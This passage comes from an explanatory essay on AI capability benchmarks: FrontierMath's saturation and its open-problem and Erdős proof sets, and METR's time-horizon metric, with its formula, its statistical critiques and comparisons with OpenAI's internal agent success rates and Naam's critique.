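GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised tier in September 2026, or 40 of its 41 hidden problems. It also solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was close to his own. His comment is better evidence of mathematical skill than the score, because he had looked at the argument as well as the answer. GPT-5.4 Pro, by contrast, appears to have solved one Tier 4 problem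 by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

Some forecasters had predicted the early rise well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey whose median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, against a result of 40.7%. The writer Benjamin Todd forecast in August 2025 that the best score would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, as he recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The best score passed his 2026 figure within months and reached 94% by September 2026. The correction of the answer key contributed to that last jump, but his forecast was already too low on the old version. Todd said he had often placed his forecasts between an older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and that the faster one had continued.

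Todd had also expected a wider gap between answering hard problems with known answers and finding something new. Epoch now tests the second ability directly with FrontierMath: Open Problems. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, this set launched in January 2026 and contains problems that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a computer can check. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of them. Because the problems are unsolved, there is no stored solution for a funder to see, which removes the old dispute over access.

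Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a second test, which requires complete proofs. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 significant problems from his website's list of 652 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each attempt is limited to $300 and 72 hours. At the launch in September, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while four other models solved none. With repeated attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

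The 3% score understates what AI can do in mathematics. Todd noted that by October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Writing a proof in Lean can be an enormous job in itself. An OpenAI model's 18-page proof for another Erdős problem became 1.2 million lines of Lean because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean.

Epoch can't hold these problems back, and solutions will enter training data as people publish them. It proposes discarding the problems solved before a model's training cutoff and comparing models on the rest. The set will shrink as mathematicians and AI systems solve more problems, so Epoch will eventually need new ones for this test too.

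## Does METR's time horizon measure what AI can do?

FrontierMath was a useful measure of progress until GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of it. METR's time horizon has no maximum score, but it is useful only if models that succeed on METR's tasks also succeed at the work people want done.

### From human time to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the first task suite, TH1, which has 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A computer scores every attempt.

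Professionals with about five years' experience made timed attempts at most of the tasks. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so successes of one hour and four hours give two hours. On tasks of a minute or more, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, and the failures don't count towards the average. Where METR has no usable time, it uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR did this for 29% of the 228 tasks in its second suite, TH1.1.

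An AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* · log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the system's chance of completing a task that takes a human *t* minutes, and the left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A higher *α* means a more capable system. Each time *t* doubles, the log odds fall by *β*.

Suppose a system has a *β* of 0.6 and a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes. At 60 minutes the odds are even, so the left side is zero and *α* is 0.6 × log₂(60), or about 3.5. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Each halving of task length raises the log odds by 0.6, so reaching 1.39 takes 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 halvings, which gives an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than one hour, so the log odds are −1.2 and the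 chance of success is 23%.

The same system can therefore have a horizon of an hour or of 12 minutes, depending on how reliable it has to be. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio in practice, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. At 99% reliability, the curve in this example gives a horizon of about 18 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the estimate.

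METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete, although people often take it to mean that the system can work alone for two hours. The paper adds that AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing every task of that length.

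### From two seconds to a working week

Kwa and colleagues found that the best horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025 (207 days, 95% confidence interval 166 to 240). Growth seemed faster towards the end of the period, and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days.

In January 2026, METR released TH1.1, a version with more long tasks. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. But METR had human timings for only 5 of the suite's 31 long tasks.

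METR can locate a system's 50% point only if the suite has enough tasks that the system usually fails, and soon few such tasks were left for the best systems. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, called the suite nearly saturated. METR marked all estimates above 16 hours as unreliable in May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

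In November 2026, METR published results from a third suite, TH2, which includes much longer tasks. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

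| System | Release | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes | Nguyen and Fithian |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | Faisal |

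The figures come from different task suites, so small differences between them are not meaningful, but the overall rise still fits the faster trend better. Starting from o3's 110 minutes, a seven-month doubling time would give a time horizon of about 10 hours by September 2026, and a 3.6-month doubling time would give about 48 hours.

### Equal steps on the chart, unequal gains

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on TH1.1. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A system that could do 3-minute tasks needed little improvement to do 30-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours was much harder, although both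 steps are tenfold and look the same size on METR's chart.

This mostly affects models from around the time of GPT-4, because the old and new methods give nearly the same horizons for the strongest systems. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart therefore seems to track relative ability well, even where its labels in minutes are off. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that the relationship could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than a day, the range TH2 was meant to cover.

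METR treats its human task times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a November post on the forum LessWrong, instead allowed for the small number of attempts on each task and for tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because someone giving up after five hours is evidence that the task is long. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

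The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons because an error that lengthens every human time by the same factor also lengthens every system's horizon by that factor, so the growth rate doesn't change. An error of a factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings, which at the recent pace would shift a forecast by a little over four months.

An error that grows with task length would matter more. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the long tasks would take an average professional longer than METR recorded, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows.

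### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks have clear instructions, need no background knowledge of a project, and come with a program that checks whether the solver succeeds. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messier, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Among tasks of equal length, AI systems did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks, so messiness seemed to lower the horizon without slowing its growth.

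Automatic scoring also makes AI systems look more capable. METR reports that AI systems do substantially worse when people judge the whole result, because code can pass every test and still be too poorly organised or documented to use.

The time horizon also depends on whose times are used to measure task length. Kwa and colleagues gave AI systems a small set of real tasks from METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times longer on these tasks than the staff who maintained the code. The AI systems succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the staff's times would predict. METR therefore compares a two-hour horizon to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

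Outside software, METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all paid work. The method also works poorly in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study in which human time barely predicted AI success at understanding videos, and work by Mertens and colleagues that found a weak relationship between the two across a broad range of jobs. A weak relationship means *β* is close to zero. Because the 50% horizon in minutes is 2 to the power of *α*/*β*, a tiny change in *β* can then multiply the horizon many times.

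The November update also included tasks that depend on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI research needs both skills, and a time horizon of a working week on checkable tasks does not measure them.

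### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system able to carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A November report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how often OpenAI's coding agents succeed at the jobs staff give them.

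In October, agents working without help completed 46% of tasks that take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models for users.

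METR's formula can convert these rates into approximate horizons if we treat all tasks in a band as having the same length, near the middle of the band (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success at 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success at 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Two bands are too few to test the formula, and the 80% figures lie far outside both bands. Still, the implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's recent pace, while the 80% horizon barely changed. OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks but were still unreliable on short ones.

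### Naam's case against the extrapolations

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do at work. Naam estimates that, at 80% success, the chart would give OpenAI's models horizons 33 times as long as the company observes internally, and Google's models horizons 41 times as long. The ratios rise to 133 and 177 when he uses 26.7 hours, his estimate for the best system on 1 September. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply.

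Naam estimated the METR horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*). Like METR's method, the ECI estimates the systems' ability and the tests' difficulty together, but it doesn't express the result in an outside unit such as minutes.

Naam discusses the objection that the ECI may be the wrong measure for this purpose. The index mixes skills that don't always rise together. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on software benchmarks. Converting the overall scores to time horizons would give Astra the longer software horizon. The ECI can also hide differences in practical work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested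 those two models on Epoch AI's own tasks. They roughly tie on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard Epoch expects of its employees, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

METR's new results can be used to check the conversion. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and its 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter, then its 80% horizon is about 7 to 10 hours. Naam's ratio of 33 implies 6.6 hours, which looks reasonable. His estimate of 26.7 hours looks too high, as do the ratios of 133 and 177.

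Another objection is that some of the internal tasks may be impossible, for example because the agent lacks access to a system or because the researcher's idea can't work. This is less of a problem for METR's tasks, most of which people have completed. If 15% of tasks were impossible at every length, a system would have to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% of all tasks. For the invented system with a one-hour horizon, this would cut the 80% horizon from 12 minutes to under two and a half, but the 50% horizon only from 60 minutes to 40. Naam's choice of 80% therefore makes the gap especially sensitive to impossible tasks. At 50%, METR's 40 hours is about 18 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's data.

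Task selection could also affect the comparison, because researchers choose which jobs to delegate. As agents improve, researchers probably give them harder jobs of the same length, which would make success rates rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

The remaining gap may come partly from whose time each side counts. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a job that takes that researcher two hours could take an outside contractor 10 to 36 hours, judging by METR's experiment with its own code. That would account for most or all of the gap at 50%. Naam would still be right about the practical point, because a "working week" on METR's scale is a poor guide to which of OpenAI's own jobs an agent can finish, and a manager there needs to know that.

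Naam also considers whether Anthropic might be far ahead of the two companies in his data. Outsiders can't easily tell. METR depends on AI companies for access to unreleased models and internal evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra (2026) concluded from that version, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic already seemed to be advancing at least twice as fast as it had before AI contributed much to the work.

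### Can the scale reach a month?

Measured time horizons have grown faster than Cotra expected. In January 2026, when the longest was about five hours, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance of more than 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and in March she called her software forecasts much too conservative. In November, METR reported a horizon of a working week, or about 40 hours, which is at the top of her January range but was measured on a different task suite.

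A working month of 167 hours is only two doublings beyond that. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the best systems would reach a one-month time horizon in spring 2027, whereas Kwa and colleagues' original extrapolation gave dates between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

But Cotra doubts that month-long tasks can all be measured on a single scale. METR counts only a coherent piece of work as a long task, so it treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Month-long projects are harder to classify. One may divide into hundreds of pieces that separate agents can do at the same time, while another may involve fixing a complex system in which each repair reveals the next fault. Both would take a person 167 hours, but a system that can finish the first might make no progress on the second.
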